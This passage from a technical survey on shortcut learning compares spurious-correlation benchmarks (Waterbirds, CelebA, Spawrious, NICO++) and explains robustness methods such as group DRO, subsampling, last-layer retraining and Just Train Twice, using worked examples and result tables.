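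| Men, blond | 1,387 | 182 | 180 |

The shortcut works differently here than in Waterbirds. Labeling every woman "blond" and every man "not blond" would be correct for only 55.1% of the training pictures, because most of the women aren't blond either. Labeling everyone "not blond" would be correct for 85.1%, and no rule based only on gender does better. Gender still helps when combined with other evidence, since 24.2% of the women are blond and only 2.0% of the men. A classifier can require stronger evidence of blond hair when the face looks male. Low accuracy on blond men therefore reflects both the rarity of blond hair in general and its even greater rarity among men.

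The groups also leave out other differences between pictures. In one test from *Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets*, the blond men wore no glasses in the training pictures but all wore glasses in the test pictures. Group DRO's worst-group accuracy was 59.8%, compared with 89.3% on the usual split. A high score on CelebA is therefore weak evidence that a classifier will work on blond men who look different from those in the training set.

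*Spawrious* (Lynch, Dovonon and colleagues, 2023) used an image generator to gain more control. Its 152,064 pictures show four dog breeds (bulldog, dachshund, labrador and corgi) against six backgrounds (beach, desert, dirt, jungle, mountain and snow). The prompts also varied the dog's fur, its pose and the time of day. An automatic captioning program then described each picture, and the researchers kept those whose captions contained important keywords such as "dog".

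Every breed has the same number of pictures, which removes the class imbalance that complicates CelebA and Waterbirds. The collection offers two kinds of shortcut, each in three levels of difficulty:

- **One-to-one:** Each breed has its own background. In the easy version, 97% of the bulldogs in one part of the training data are in a desert and 3% are on a beach, while in another part the figures are 87% and 13%. The other breeds have the same proportions, with the beach as the background they share. In testing, all the bulldogs are on dirt, which was the labradors' background in training.
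- **Many-to-many:** Two breeds share two backgrounds. In the easy version, bulldogs and dachshunds appear on dirt and in the jungle, while labradors and corgis appear in snow and on the beach. The two pairs of breeds exchange backgrounds in testing. The background narrows the answer to two breeds in training, but the classifier has to look at the dog to choose between them.

The varying proportions in the one-to-one training data may let a method detect that the background is unreliable. The test is also stricter than the one in Waterbirds, because it uses combinations of breed and background that are absent from training. All the methods Lynch and colleagues tried scored 98% to 99% on new pictures with the training combinations, but a ResNet-50 trained in the ordinary way averaged only about 70% on the test combinations.

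The difficulty levels have no theory behind them. Lynch and colleagues assigned them according to how well an ordinary classifier did. The control is also incomplete, since the researchers chose the words in the instructions but not every detail that the generator added. The three designs compare as follows:

| | Waterbirds | CelebA | Spawrious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the pictures | Birds pasted onto scenes | Photographs | Image generator |
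| What the designers control | Background and its proportions | Choice of label and attribute | Breed, background and their proportions |
| Are the classes balanced? | No | No | Yes |
| Counterexamples in training | 240 | Few blond men, but most women are not blond | None with the test combinations |
| Main weakness | Pasting and wrong labels | Attribute tangled with other traits | Unrequested details from the generator |

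### When benchmarks disagree

If these benchmarks all measured the same ability, a training method that did well on one should do well on the others. Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024) checked this in *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, using published results from SubpopBench, a software library that runs 22 methods on many datasets. Scores on Waterbirds and CelebA were only mildly correlated. Scores on Waterbirds were negatively correlated with scores on NICO++, a collection of photographs of objects, plants and animals in settings such as grass, rock and water. The best method on Waterbirds, DFR, was the second worst on NICO++.

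A benchmark can produce a meaningless ranking if all the methods score nearly the same on it, but that was not the case here. The worst-group accuracies had a standard deviation of 6.2 points on Waterbirds and 5.8 on NICO++, although the average was far lower on NICO++ (37.8% against 78.4%). Bell and colleagues therefore asked whether each benchmark was a valid measure of resistance to shortcuts. They proposed three requirements:

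1. **Ordinary training must fail.** If a classifier trained by ERM does equally well in every group, there is nothing for a better method to fix. The measure is the standard deviation of its test accuracy across groups. The imaginary Waterbirds classifier above has a value of about 15 points.
2. **Methods must score differently.** The measure is the standard deviation of worst-group accuracy across methods.
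3. **Similar benchmarks must agree.** Two benchmarks in which the shortcut causes a similar amount of difficulty should rank methods similarly, and less similar benchmarks should agree less.

To apply the third requirement, Bell and colleagues needed a measure of how much difficulty a shortcut causes. *Mutual information*, a common measure of association, depends only on how often each label occurs with each attribute. Its value for Waterbirds would stay the same if random noise replaced every background, even though no classifier could then use the backgrounds. Bell and colleagues needed a measure that also reflected how easily a network can learn the shortcut and the core feature. This is the availability that Hermann and her coauthors varied.

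### The statistic K

Bell and colleagues train the same network twice. One copy, M_ERM, receives ordinary training. The other, M_RW, receives reweighted training, in which every group counts equally. In Waterbirds, a waterbird on land then counts about 62 times as much as a landbird on land. The researchers compare the two networks on the test pictures X and labels Y of the worst group:

K = log [ P(Y | X, M_RW) / P(Y | X, M_ERM) ].

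P is the probability that a network assigns to the correct labels. K is positive if reweighting makes the correct labels more probable, and zero if it makes no difference. Suppose the ordinary network gives "waterbird" a probability of 0.20 on a typical picture of a waterbird on land, and the reweighted network gives it 0.75. The ratio is 3.75, and its natural logarithm is 1.32, which is the K that Bell and colleagues report for Waterbirds.

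This reading assumes that K is an average per picture, although the printed formula covers the whole group. Over a group of 642 pictures, a ratio of 3.75 would be a difference of only about 0.2% per picture. Sagawa and colleagues raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds by 24 points with a similar kind of reweighting. A 0.2% difference is too small to fit that result, so an average is more plausible.

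| Benchmark | K | Spread across groups | Spread across methods | Agreement measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 2.39 | 23.61 | 13.90 | 0.34 |
| Waterbirds | 1.32 | 12.65 | 5.31 | 0.41 |
| Citybirds | 1.32 | 15.57 | 11.01 | 0.41 |
| Animals vs. Plants | 0.22 | 6.47 | 2.96 | −0.01 |
| ImageNet-9 | −0.01 | 0.65 | 2.16 | 0.03 |
| MultiNLI | −0.15 | 10.81 | 10.89 | −0.04 |

The last column shows how fast agreement falls as benchmarks become less alike. For Waterbirds, the correlation with another benchmark's scores falls by about 0.41 for each unit of difference in K. A value near zero means the benchmark agrees about as well with dissimilar benchmarks as with similar ones.

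On this evidence, Waterbirds and CelebA meet all three requirements. CelebA's K of 2.39 corresponds to a ratio of about 11 per picture, so the shortcut accounts for even more of the difficulty there. A benchmark can be valid in this sense and still be unacceptable. Bell and colleagues argue that nobody should use CelebA for this purpose, because its binary gender labels reinforce views that could harm people who don't fit the labels.

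ImageNet-9 fails all three requirements when SubpopBench uses it to rank training methods. SubpopBench uses only the original photographs and has no record of their backgrounds, so its groups are the nine classes. Reweighting by class cannot correct a reliance on backgrounds, and K would be close to zero even if the reliance were strong. This does not contradict the background gap that Xiao and colleagues measured, and the tests with swapped backgrounds can still be valid.

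Bell and colleagues built Citybirds and Animals vs. Plants to check their approach. Citybirds copies Waterbirds but uses urban and rural backgrounds, and it has the same K. In Animals vs. Plants, the attribute is whether the picture comes from Asia or Europe, which a network can hardly tell, and K is low as expected. When they altered existing benchmarks, K rose if they strengthened the correlation or added noise to the birds, and fell if they added noise to the backgrounds. Corrupting the attribute labels made K less able to detect the shortcut, which fits the result for ImageNet-9.

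A low K can also mean that reweighting didn't work. In MultiNLI, a text benchmark, the shortcut is that words such as "never" often appear when one sentence contradicts another. Sagawa and colleagues found that reweighting did not help on MultiNLI, while group DRO improved worst-group accuracy by about 11 points. The negative K might therefore reflect the reweighting method more than the shortcut. However, when Bell and colleagues computed K with group DRO instead of reweighting, they got nearly the same values across their datasets (a correlation of 0.97).

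The verdicts also involve some judgment. The paper gives no cutoff for a passing score, and it treats a spread across methods of 2.96 as enough for Animals vs. Plants but 2.16 as too little for ImageNet-9. The agreement measure for each benchmark is based on only a few comparisons. Citybirds may also inflate the score for Waterbirds, since the researchers designed Citybirds as a near copy of Waterbirds.

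NICO++ has a K of −0.47, so it may disagree with Waterbirds because shortcuts are not the main reason that NICO++ is hard. Bell and colleagues recommend calculating K for a new dataset, finding the benchmark with the closest value, and using the method that did best on that benchmark. They tested this on eight datasets, treating each in turn as the new one, and it gave the best or joint best result on five. But its average worst-group accuracy over the eight was 71.8%, compared with 71.5% for the method with the best average on all benchmarks and 72.3% for the method with the best average on the valid ones. The evidence for discarding invalid benchmarks is therefore slightly better than the evidence for matching by K, and both gains are small.

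### Small groups and statistical certainty

Some disagreement between benchmarks is due to chance, because worst-group accuracy often depends on few pictures. If a classifier's true accuracy in a group is a and the test includes n pictures from that group, the standard error of the measured accuracy is

√(a(1 − a) / n).

In a benchmark comparison, Sagawa and colleagues report that ordinary training had a worst-group accuracy of 63.7% on Waterbirds, with a standard error of 1.9 points, and 47.8% on CelebA, with a standard error of 3.7 points. The formula gives the same standard errors for groups of 642 and 180 pictures, respectively. The next table assumes a true accuracy of 80%.

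| Pictures in the group | Where this size occurs | Standard error | Range of about 95% of measured scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 642 | Waterbirds on land, test | 1.6 points | 77% to 83% |
| 180 | Blond men, test | 3.0 points | 74% to 86% |
| 133 | Waterbirds on land, validation | 3.5 points | 73% to 87% |
| 13 | Waterbirds on land, skewed validation set | 11.1 points | 58% to 100% |

The last row comes from *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (2026), which uses a version of Waterbirds with a validation set as skewed as the training set. A single picture changes the group's score by 7.7 points. In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026), some validation sets had only two pictures per minority group, so a group's accuracy could only be 0%, 50% or 100%. The researchers used those sets to choose between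 models and blamed this coarseness for erratic results. At a true accuracy of 80%, a group needs 1,600 pictures to reduce the standard error to one point.

Taking the lowest score among several groups also biases the estimate of worst-group accuracy downward. If a classifier has a true accuracy of 80% in each of four groups, and the test has 180 pictures per group, the lowest measured score will be about 77% on average. The bias is small when one group is clearly the worst, as with ordinary training on CelebA. It grows as a method achieves its aim of making accuracy more even across groups.

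Two methods are easier to compare if they classify the same pictures, because only the pictures on which they disagree matter. For example, if both methods classify 180 pictures of blond men, and method A alone is right on 14 while method B alone is right on 4, A leads by 10 pictures, or 5.6 percentage points. If the methods were equally good, the lead would typically vary by about √18 ≈ 4.2 pictures, so a lead of 10 would be unusual. Someone with only the two accuracy scores could not make this calculation and would have to treat a 5.6-point gap on so few pictures as inconclusive.

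These formulas don't account for variation in training. The worst group in Waterbirds has only 56 training pictures, and a network may learn different things from them depending on its random starting point and the order of the examples. In their later study of model size, Sagawa and colleagues found that worst-group error could be unstable between passes through the training data, so they reported the average of the last ten passes. Idrissi and colleagues trained each method five times and tested every run on the same pictures. Group DRO's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds had a standard deviation of 3.4 points across those runs.

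Rankings change easily with this much variation. Idrissi and colleagues found no statistically significant difference on Waterbirds or CelebA among the methods that use group labels in training, or among those that do not, although five runs are too few to rule out modest differences. Even the best method on a single benchmark is uncertain. DFR was best on Waterbirds in the published results that Bell and colleagues reanalyzed, but LISA was best when they ran the comparison themselves. Chance could also explain the weak negative correlation between Waterbirds and NICO++, because two unrelated sets of scores for 22 methods would typically have a correlation of about 0.2 in either direction.

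## Training with group labels

The 56 waterbirds on land make up 1.2% of the Waterbirds training set, so misclassifying them adds little to the average loss that ordinary training (ERM) minimizes. Developers can make those 56 pictures count for more by changing the loss, changing how often each group appears in training, or training normally and then correcting only the last layer. All three approaches need *group labels*, which record the class and attribute of each training example. The network never receives the attribute as an input, so it can classify new pictures that have no group label.

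### The group DRO objective

Sagawa and colleagues built Waterbirds to test group DRO, an existing idea that they adapted to large networks. Let L_g(θ) be the average loss on the training examples in group g. Group DRO looks for the model settings θ that make the highest group loss as low as possible:

minimize over θ: max over g of L_g(θ).

Suppose model A has a loss of 1.6 on waterbirds on land and 0.1 on every other group, while model B has a loss of 0.5 on all four. Model A's average loss on the training set is about 0.12, so ERM favors it. Group DRO favors model B, because its highest group loss is 0.5, compared with 1.6 for model A.

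A training procedure could simply work on whichever group is currently worst, but Sagawa and her coauthors found an earlier algorithm of this kind unstable. They gave each group a weight q_g instead, with the weights adding up to 1, and rewrote the objective as

minimize over θ: max over q of Σ q_g L_g(θ).

The maximum is the same as before, because the sum is highest when the worst group has all the weight. But the weights can now change gradually. Each training step has four parts:

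1. Pick a group at random, with equal chances, then pick an example from it and calculate the loss ℓ.
2. Multiply the group's weight by e^(ηℓ), where η is a step size.
3. Divide all the weights by their sum, so that they add up to 1 again.
4. Adjust the model to reduce the loss on the example, in proportion to the group's new weight.

In practice, each step uses a batch of examples, so several weights can change at once. The table shows one step with η = 0.5, starting from equal weights.

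| Group | Old weight | Loss | e^(0.5 × loss) | Product | New weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 0.25 | 0.1 | 1.05 | 0.263 | 0.18 |
| Landbirds on water | 0.25 | 0.9 | 1.57 | 0.392 | 0.26 |
| Waterbirds on land | 0.25 | 1.6 | 2.23 | 0.556 | 0.37 |
| Waterbirds on water | 0.25 | 0.2 | 1.11 | 0.276 | 0.19 |

Dividing the products by their sum, about 1.49, gives the new weights. Waterbirds on land now count about twice as much as landbirds on land. If the losses stayed the same for ten steps, waterbirds on land would have 97% of the weight. In real training, the extra weight lowers that group's loss, and the emphasis then moves to another group. Real step sizes also tend to be smaller. With the step size of 0.1 that Idrissi and colleagues used, the first step would raise the highest weight only to 0.27.

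Training with the algorithm takes less than 5% longer than ordinary training. Sagawa and her coauthors proved that its error shrinks in proportion to 1/√T after T steps, but only for convex losses, where training can't get stuck at a point that is only locally the best. The proof doesn't cover neural networks, because their losses aren't convex.

Convexity also determines whether training with fixed group weights can find the model with the lowest worst-group loss. Suppose there are two groups and three possible models. The first model has losses of 0 and 1 on the two groups, the second has losses of 1 and 0, and the third has a loss of 0.6 on both. With fixed weights w and 1 − w, the weighted losses of the three models are 1 − w, w and 0.6. One of the first two is always 0.5 or less, so no fixed weights would select the third model, although it has the lowest worst-group loss. Sagawa and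 colleagues give a similar counterexample and prove that suitable fixed weights exist when the losses are convex.

### When the network fits every training example

Group DRO can fail when a large network fits its whole training set. Every group's loss is then close to zero, so the multipliers are all close to 1 and the weights stop changing. The worst-group training loss can hardly go lower, even if the network has memorized the minority examples and misclassifies new ones. The objective doesn't measure that failure because it depends only on the training examples.

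Sagawa and her coauthors therefore made the training set harder to memorize. They either penalized large network weights more strongly (for Waterbirds, at 10,000 times the usual strength) or stopped training early, after one pass through the data instead of 300. The table shows worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds.

| Setting | ERM, training | ERM, test | Group DRO, training | Group DRO, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
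| Usual penalty, full training | 100.0% | 60.0% | 100.0% | 76.9% |
| Strong penalty | 35.7% | 21.3% | 97.5% | 84.6% |
| Early stopping | 7.1% | 6.7% | 74.2% | 86.0% |

The strong penalty helped group DRO and hurt ERM. It keeps the network from fitting every training example, and ERM can still keep its average loss low by misclassifying the small groups. Group DRO minimizes the loss of the worst group, so the same errors would raise its objective. The penalty also narrows the gap between training and test accuracy, so good training results on the small groups carry over to new pictures.

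Without these measures, group DRO's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was still 17 points higher than ERM's, although the researchers describe the two methods as performing similarly. On CelebA, both methods had a worst-group accuracy of 41.1%. With early stopping, group DRO reached 88.3% on CelebA and ERM 25.0%.

Even with the strong penalty, accuracy in the smallest Waterbirds group was 15.4 points lower on new pictures than in training, compared with 1.0 point in the largest group. To offset this gap, the researchers added C/√n_g to each group's loss, where n_g is the group's size and C is a tunable setting. At C = 2, this adds 0.27 for the 56 waterbirds on land and 0.03 for the 3,498 landbirds on land. The smaller group therefore needs a lower training loss before training shifts its emphasis to other groups. This raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 84.6% to 90.5%, while average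 accuracy fell from 96.6% to 93.7%. After a wider search over settings, worst-group accuracy was 91.4% with group DRO and 63.7% with ERM.

Imperfect group labels can still help. One CelebA experiment replaced gender with "wearing lipstick" and added four irrelevant attributes, such as eyeglasses, for a total of 64 groups. Training with these groups gave a worst-group accuracy of 78.9% on the original four groups, compared with 86.7% for training with the correct groups and 37.8% for ERM with the same penalty. Lipstick is closely related to gender, though, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when the labels miss the shortcut entirely.

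### Negation words in MultiNLI

The same approach works on text. In MultiNLI, the task is to decide whether the second sentence in a pair follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. The shortcut is a negation word ("nobody", "no", "never" or "nothing") in the second sentence. In the training data, 76.1% of the pairs with such a word are contradictions, compared with 30.0% of the others. A model that relies on negation could fail on a pair like "The shop is closed all winter" and "The shop is never open in January", where the second sentence follows from the first. Pairs of this kind are the smallest of the six groups, with 1,521 of the 206,175 training examples.

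Sagawa and colleagues trained BERT, a language model from 2018, on this task. After 20 passes through the data, worst-group accuracy was 65.7% with ERM and 66.4% with group DRO. After only three passes, it was 66.0% with ERM and 77.7% with group DRO. Average accuracy after three passes was 82.8% with ERM and 81.4% with group DRO. Early stopping was therefore essential here too, but a stronger weight penalty didn't help.

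Giving every group the same fixed weight also didn't help. Accuracy in the worst group was 64.8%, slightly lower than with ERM, apparently because training focused on the rarest group and did worse on the others. Group DRO can avoid this because it reduces a group's influence once another group has a higher loss.

### Subsampling and reweighting

Idrissi and colleagues asked whether simpler methods could match group DRO. *Group subsampling* randomly discards examples before training until every group is the same size as the smallest. On Waterbirds this leaves 4 × 56 = 224 of the 4,795 pictures. *Group reweighting* keeps all the examples but draws from each group equally often, so it repeats examples from the small groups. The table gives worst-group accuracy with the standard deviation over five runs. In CivilComments, a model classifies online comments as toxic or not, and the attribute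 is whether a comment mentions an identity such as a gender or religion.

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 85.5 ± 1.0% | 79.7 ± 3.7% | 67.6 ± 1.2% | 61.3 ± 2.0% |
| Group reweighting | 87.6 ± 1.6% | 84.3 ± 1.8% | 69.6 ± 1.0% | 72.0 ± 1.9% |
| Group subsampling | 89.1 ± 1.1% | 85.6 ± 2.3% | 68.9 ± 0.8% | 71.8 ± 1.4% |
| Group DRO | 87.1 ± 3.4% | 86.9 ± 1.1% | 78.0 ± 0.7% | 69.9 ± 1.2% |

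The three methods with group labels performed similarly except on MultiNLI, where group DRO was more than eight points ahead. Idrissi and his coauthors conjecture, plausibly, that subsampling is too drastic a correction for the mild shortcut in MultiNLI. Only 7% of the training pairs contain a negation word, so the network has to learn other features anyway. Subsampling discards more than 95% of the pairs to remove this limited correlation, and losing that data may hurt performance more than the correlation did.

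Reweighting and subsampling differ most in long training runs. As in Idrissi's toy problem, the benefit of reweighting can fade, while subsampling is more stable. In *The Group Robustness is in the Details*, LaBonte, Hill and colleagues (2024) saw worst-group accuracy collapse during long training on CelebA and CivilComments when they sampled the classes equally often. They attribute the collapse to overfitting on repeated minority examples.

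Stopping early makes reweighting more like subsampling. In one pass over CelebA, reweighting draws about 40,700 pictures from each group. The network sees each picture of a blond man about 29 times on average, but sees only about 44% of the pictures of people who aren't blond. (Idrissi and his coauthors give the 44% for three passes, but the group sizes imply that it applies to one.) By the time the network has seen the rest, it has had many more chances to memorize the blond men.

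### What tuning and validation labels contributed

ERM's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 63.7% in Sagawa's final comparison and 85.5% in Idrissi's, with the same network design. Group DRO's advantage over ERM shrank from 27.7 points to 1.6, partly because Idrissi's group tuned ERM as thoroughly as the other methods. For each method, they tried 50 random combinations of settings, including learning rate, penalty strength and batch size, and trained the network five times with each combination. They then chose the combination and stopping point with the highest worst-group accuracy on the validation set.

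The choice of validation score can't explain the whole difference, because Sagawa and her coauthors also used worst-group accuracy to decide when to stop training. But their search was narrower, covering three penalty strengths with a fixed batch size of 128, while Idrissi's five best ERM settings on Waterbirds had an average batch size of about four. Small batches may have helped, but the comparison doesn't isolate their effect.

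Selecting a model by worst-group accuracy requires group labels in the validation set, even for ERM. To measure what these labels contribute, Idrissi and colleagues repeated the selection using average validation accuracy. They also restricted the choice to models with a weak penalty and no early stopping. The table shows worst-group accuracy averaged over the four benchmarks.

| Method | Selected by worst group | Selected by average accuracy | Weak penalty, no early stopping | Minutes per pass |
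|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 73.5% | 57.9% | 64.1% | 39 |
| Group reweighting | 78.4% | 61.2% | 66.4% | 33 |
| Group subsampling | 78.8% | 68.4% | 77.3% | 5 |
| Group DRO | 80.5% | 65.6% | 70.2% | 39 |

ERM with group labels only for selection (73.5%) did better than group DRO with group labels only for training (65.6%). On these benchmarks, group labels therefore helped more in the validation set than in the training set. Calling tuned ERM a method without group labels is misleading, because it would have scored 57.9% without them.

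Validation labels are especially valuable on Waterbirds because its balanced validation set contains 599 pictures from the minority groups, while the much larger training set contains 240.

Subsampling depended least on regularization, losing only 1.5 points without it. It was also about seven times faster than group DRO. Idrissi and his coauthors therefore recommend trying it first. Its speed also lets a developer with a fixed budget test more settings.

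### Retraining only the last layer

If a validation set contains hundreds of labeled exceptions, using it only to choose settings seems wasteful. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, use it to train part of the network. Their method is *deep feature reweighting* (DFR), the top method on Waterbirds in the published results that Bell and colleagues reanalyzed. It relies on the structure of an image classifier, whose earlier layers turn a picture into a list of features and whose last layer adds up those features with a weight for each. DFR works as follows:

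1. Train the whole network by ERM on the ordinary training set, without group labels.
2. Discard the last layer and freeze all the others.
3. Take a group-labeled set that the network has not trained on, and cut every group to the size of the smallest. The Waterbirds validation set yields 4 × 133 = 532 pictures.
4. Train a new last layer on the features of these pictures, with a penalty on the sum of the absolute weights. This penalty sets many weights to exactly zero.
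5. Repeat the last two steps with ten random balanced subsets and average the resulting weights.

The only setting to tune is the strength of the penalty. Kirichenko and her coauthors use half of the validation set to choose it, then retrain the layer on the full set.

This can work only if the earlier layers have learned the core feature. To check this, the researchers trained networks on different versions of Waterbirds and tested them on normal pictures and on pictures of birds against a plain gray background. The table shows worst-group accuracy.

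| Training pictures | Normal test pictures | Birds on gray |
|---|---|---|
| Usual Waterbirds | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| Balanced backgrounds | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| Birds on gray | 75.2% | 95.5% |

The network trained in the usual way recognized birds on a gray background almost as well as a network trained only on such pictures. It had learned to recognize the birds, but a misleading background could outweigh them. The researchers also found that a network's score for a picture was close to the sum of its scores for the bird alone and the background alone. For example, if a bird contributes +2 toward the correct answer and its background contributes −3, the total is −1 and the network answers incorrectly. On gray, the bird's +2 is enough for a correct answer.

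These networks had already trained on ImageNet, which contains many birds, so the researchers also trained smaller networks from scratch on digits with a color shortcut. When the color matched the label in 95% of training pictures, worst-group accuracy was 40.8% with ERM and 91.6% after retraining the last layer. When it matched in 99.5%, the accuracies were 0.0% and 80.4%. A network trained without the correlation scored 94.5%. The earlier layers had kept most of the information about the digits even when the original last layer did not use it.

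The next table compares DFR with the ERM networks it started from and with the group DRO scores that Sagawa's group published. All figures are worst-group accuracies.

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 74.9% | 46.9% | 65.9% | 55.6% |
| DFR | 92.9% | 88.3% | 74.7% | 70.1% |
| Group DRO | 91.4% | 88.9% | 77.7% | 69.9% |

DFR roughly matched group DRO, although it needed group labels only in the validation set. However, it is less able to change what the earlier layers respond to. Retraining the last layer of an ImageNet network on stylized pictures raised its shape bias from 21.4% to 34.0%, while training the entire network on them raised it to 81.4%.

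### Shortcuts that survive retraining

In *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) reproduced the gain on Waterbirds and then tried DFR on photographs of skin lesions. Almost half of the benign lesions in the training set had a colored patch on the skin nearby, and none of the malignant ones did. The researchers pasted patches onto pictures of malignant lesions to fill this missing group in the validation and test sets.

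| Group | ERM | DFR |
|---|---|---|
| Benign, no patch | 94.3% | 77.7% |
| Benign, patch | 100.0% | 95.8% |
| Malignant, no patch | 64.4% | 85.8% |
| Malignant, pasted patch | 65.0% | 98.6% |

Le and her coauthors report that accuracy in the group that was originally worst rose from 64.4% to 85.8%. But retraining made a different group the worst one, so worst-group accuracy in the usual sense rose only to 77.7%. Whether the change is worthwhile depends on how harmful a missed cancer is compared with a false alarm.

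After retraining, a patch made both benign and malignant lesions easier to classify, which suggests that the network was still using patches. The new last layer may have learned to tell pasted patches from real ones, since the pasted ones always appeared with malignant lesions. The researchers didn't test this explanation.

They did look at individual features, using heatmaps of where in the picture each one responded. Some features responded only to the lesion, and others mainly to patches or other irrelevant areas. A third type responded to the lesion when there was no patch and to the patch when there was one. DFR had given zero weight to many of the irrelevant features but kept some of the mixed ones. A last layer can only scale a mixed feature as a whole, so increasing the lesion's contribution also increases the patch's.

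This suggests, but doesn't prove, that the final answers depend on patches, because the last layer could cancel the patch's contribution by subtracting another feature that responds only to patches. Le and colleagues also warn that heatmaps may be inaccurate and that their results may not extend to other datasets. Researchers could settle the question by adding and removing patches in the same picture and measuring how often the answer changes.

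Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) later investigated why the method works in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*. They first suspected that ERM squeezes the features of each class together in training and that new pictures escape this effect, but their measurements didn't support the idea. They then varied the ratio of minority to majority examples from 0.05 to 1, separately for the original training and the retraining. For a fair comparison, they also gave the ERM networks the pictures that the other networks used for retraining.

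Retraining the last layer brought significant gains only when the retraining set was better balanced than the original one. At the same ratio, it did about as well as training the whole network by ERM. The benefit therefore comes mainly from the balanced data. Retraining the last layer is a low-compute way to use such data, especially when labels exist only for a small set. MultiNLI was again an exception, since its worst-group accuracy fell as the ratio approached 1.

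### Newer comparisons

Most of these scores come from papers published between 2019 and 2022, and recent comparison tables often repeat them. For example, *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026) takes all its group DRO scores from earlier papers, including Sagawa's for Waterbirds and CelebA. ERM's score on Waterbirds varies so much between studies that a difference of a few points between a new method and a copied score means little.

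The 2026 *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* reran the methods under much harsher conditions. Most of its tasks had 800 training pictures, including eight from each minority group, and only two pictures per minority group for validation. The study also included RR-ClArC, which uses group labels to estimate the direction in the network's features that separates examples with the shortcut from those without it. It then continues training with a penalty on how much the output changes along that direction. The table gives worst-group accuracy for some of the tasks and the average over all nine.

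| Task and shortcut | Uncorrected | DFR | Group DRO | RR-ClArC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness of a square; brightness of the background | 1.8% | 4.8% | 50.3% | 53.6% |
| Smiling; strength of a watermark | 7.3% | 34.1% | 4.8% | 32.6% |
| Tumor in a tissue slide; hospital's color tint | 9.2% | 23.0% | 53.9% | 68.7% |
| Follicle pictures, with at least 93 training examples per group | 48.1% | 70.8% | 66.7% | 66.7% |
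| Average over nine tasks | 22.3% | 35.8% | 48.4% | 60.5% |

The first three rows are versions in which the shortcut matched the label in 98% of examples. DFR did poorly on most tasks but was the best of these methods on the follicle pictures, where its balanced set had 372 examples instead of 32. This is consistent with how DFR works, since the size of the smallest group limits the size of its training set.

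The study doesn't establish a general ranking of these methods. Its researchers applied group DRO to networks that had already learned the shortcut, although developers normally use it from the start of training. They also retrained DFR's last layer on pictures the network had already seen, because they had no others to spare. They chose among models using two validation pictures per minority group, which also added noise. In the square task, group DRO's average accuracy across groups was higher with error-prone automatic group labels (64.2%) than with the correct ones (61.3%).

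Group DRO can also reduce losses without improving the answers. In a text task from *STaR-DRO* (2026), standard DRO lowered the average group loss compared with ordinary fine-tuning, but it also lowered two F1 scores, which reflect both missed and false answers, by 2.11 and 1.35 points. Developers should therefore select models by each group's results on the measure they care about.

### Choosing a method

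The choice depends mostly on which data have group labels and how many examples the smallest group has. The table lists a suggested starting point for each situation.

| Situation | Method to try first | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| A trained network exists, and only a separate set has group labels | Last-layer retraining | The earlier layers may mix the core feature with the shortcut |
| The training set has group labels, and equal groups would still be large enough to learn the task | Group subsampling | It may discard useful variety |
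| Subsampling would discard too much, or the shortcut affects only a small part of the data | Group DRO with early stopping or a strong penalty | Results depend heavily on tuning |
| Developers want to keep all the data and make only a small change to training | Group reweighting with early stopping | The network may memorize the repeated examples |
| The minority groups have only a handful of examples | Collecting more exceptions before relying on any of these methods | Neither training nor model selection is reliable |

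The number of examples per group that subsampling needs depends on the task. On Waterbirds, 56 pictures per group were enough for a network pretrained on ImageNet, but on MultiNLI, 1,521 sentence pairs per group were too few to match group DRO. A developer can check whether a dataset has enough by training on balanced subsets of increasing size. If worst-group accuracy is still rising at the largest size, subsampling is probably discarding examples that would help.

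ERM should get the same number of tuning runs and the same validation labels as the method it is compared with, or the comparison will exaggerate that method's benefit. If labels are scarce, the first ones should go to a validation set with as many exceptions as possible. Those labels can be used first to choose among ordinary models and then to retrain the last layer. The final worst-group accuracy must be measured on other labeled examples, because a set used for retraining no longer shows how the network handles exceptions it has not seen.

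## Training without group labels or counterexamples

Group DRO, group subsampling and last-layer retraining all need group labels, which developers can write only once they suspect a particular shortcut. An unlabeled training set may still contain exceptions to the shortcut, such as waterbirds on land, and a training method can search for them. If the set contains no exceptions at all, such a search cannot help.

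### Just Train Twice

Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, look for unmarked exceptions among the mistakes of a partly trained network. They assume that a network learns the shortcut early, so the pictures it still gets wrong will mostly be those where the shortcut fails. The method has four steps:

1. Train a network by ERM for a limited number of passes through the data.
2. Collect every training picture that this network misclassifies. These pictures form the *error set*.
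3. Build a second training set with λ copies of each picture in the error set and one copy of every other picture.
4. Train the final network on the second set by ERM.

Training of the first network has to stop at the right time. A barely trained network makes mistakes on all kinds of pictures, and a fully trained one may make none on its training pictures, which leaves the error set empty. On Waterbirds, stopping after 40 to 60 passes through the training pictures worked well.

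Liu and his coauthors checked the error set against the benchmark's group labels and found that it included 49 of the 56 waterbirds on land (87.5%). The table gives estimates for the other groups, based on the published ratios, and shows the second training set if λ is 50.

| Group | Share of original training set | Pictures in the error set | Share of second training set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds on land | 1.2% | about 49 | 14% |
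| Landbirds on water | 3.8% | about 70 | 21% |
| Waterbirds on water | 22.0% | about 138 | 44% |
| Landbirds on land | 73.0% | about 4 | 21% |

The background matches the bird in 95% of the original pictures but only about 65% of the second set. However, more than half of the error set is waterbirds on water, where the shortcut gives the right answer. The researchers suspect that the first network misclassifies these because waterbirds are rare overall. Without them, worst-group accuracy fell from 86.7% to 80.7%. When every picture in the error set was replaced with a random one from the same group, accuracy barely changed, at 86%, so the method depends more on the proportions of the groups than on the particular pictures.

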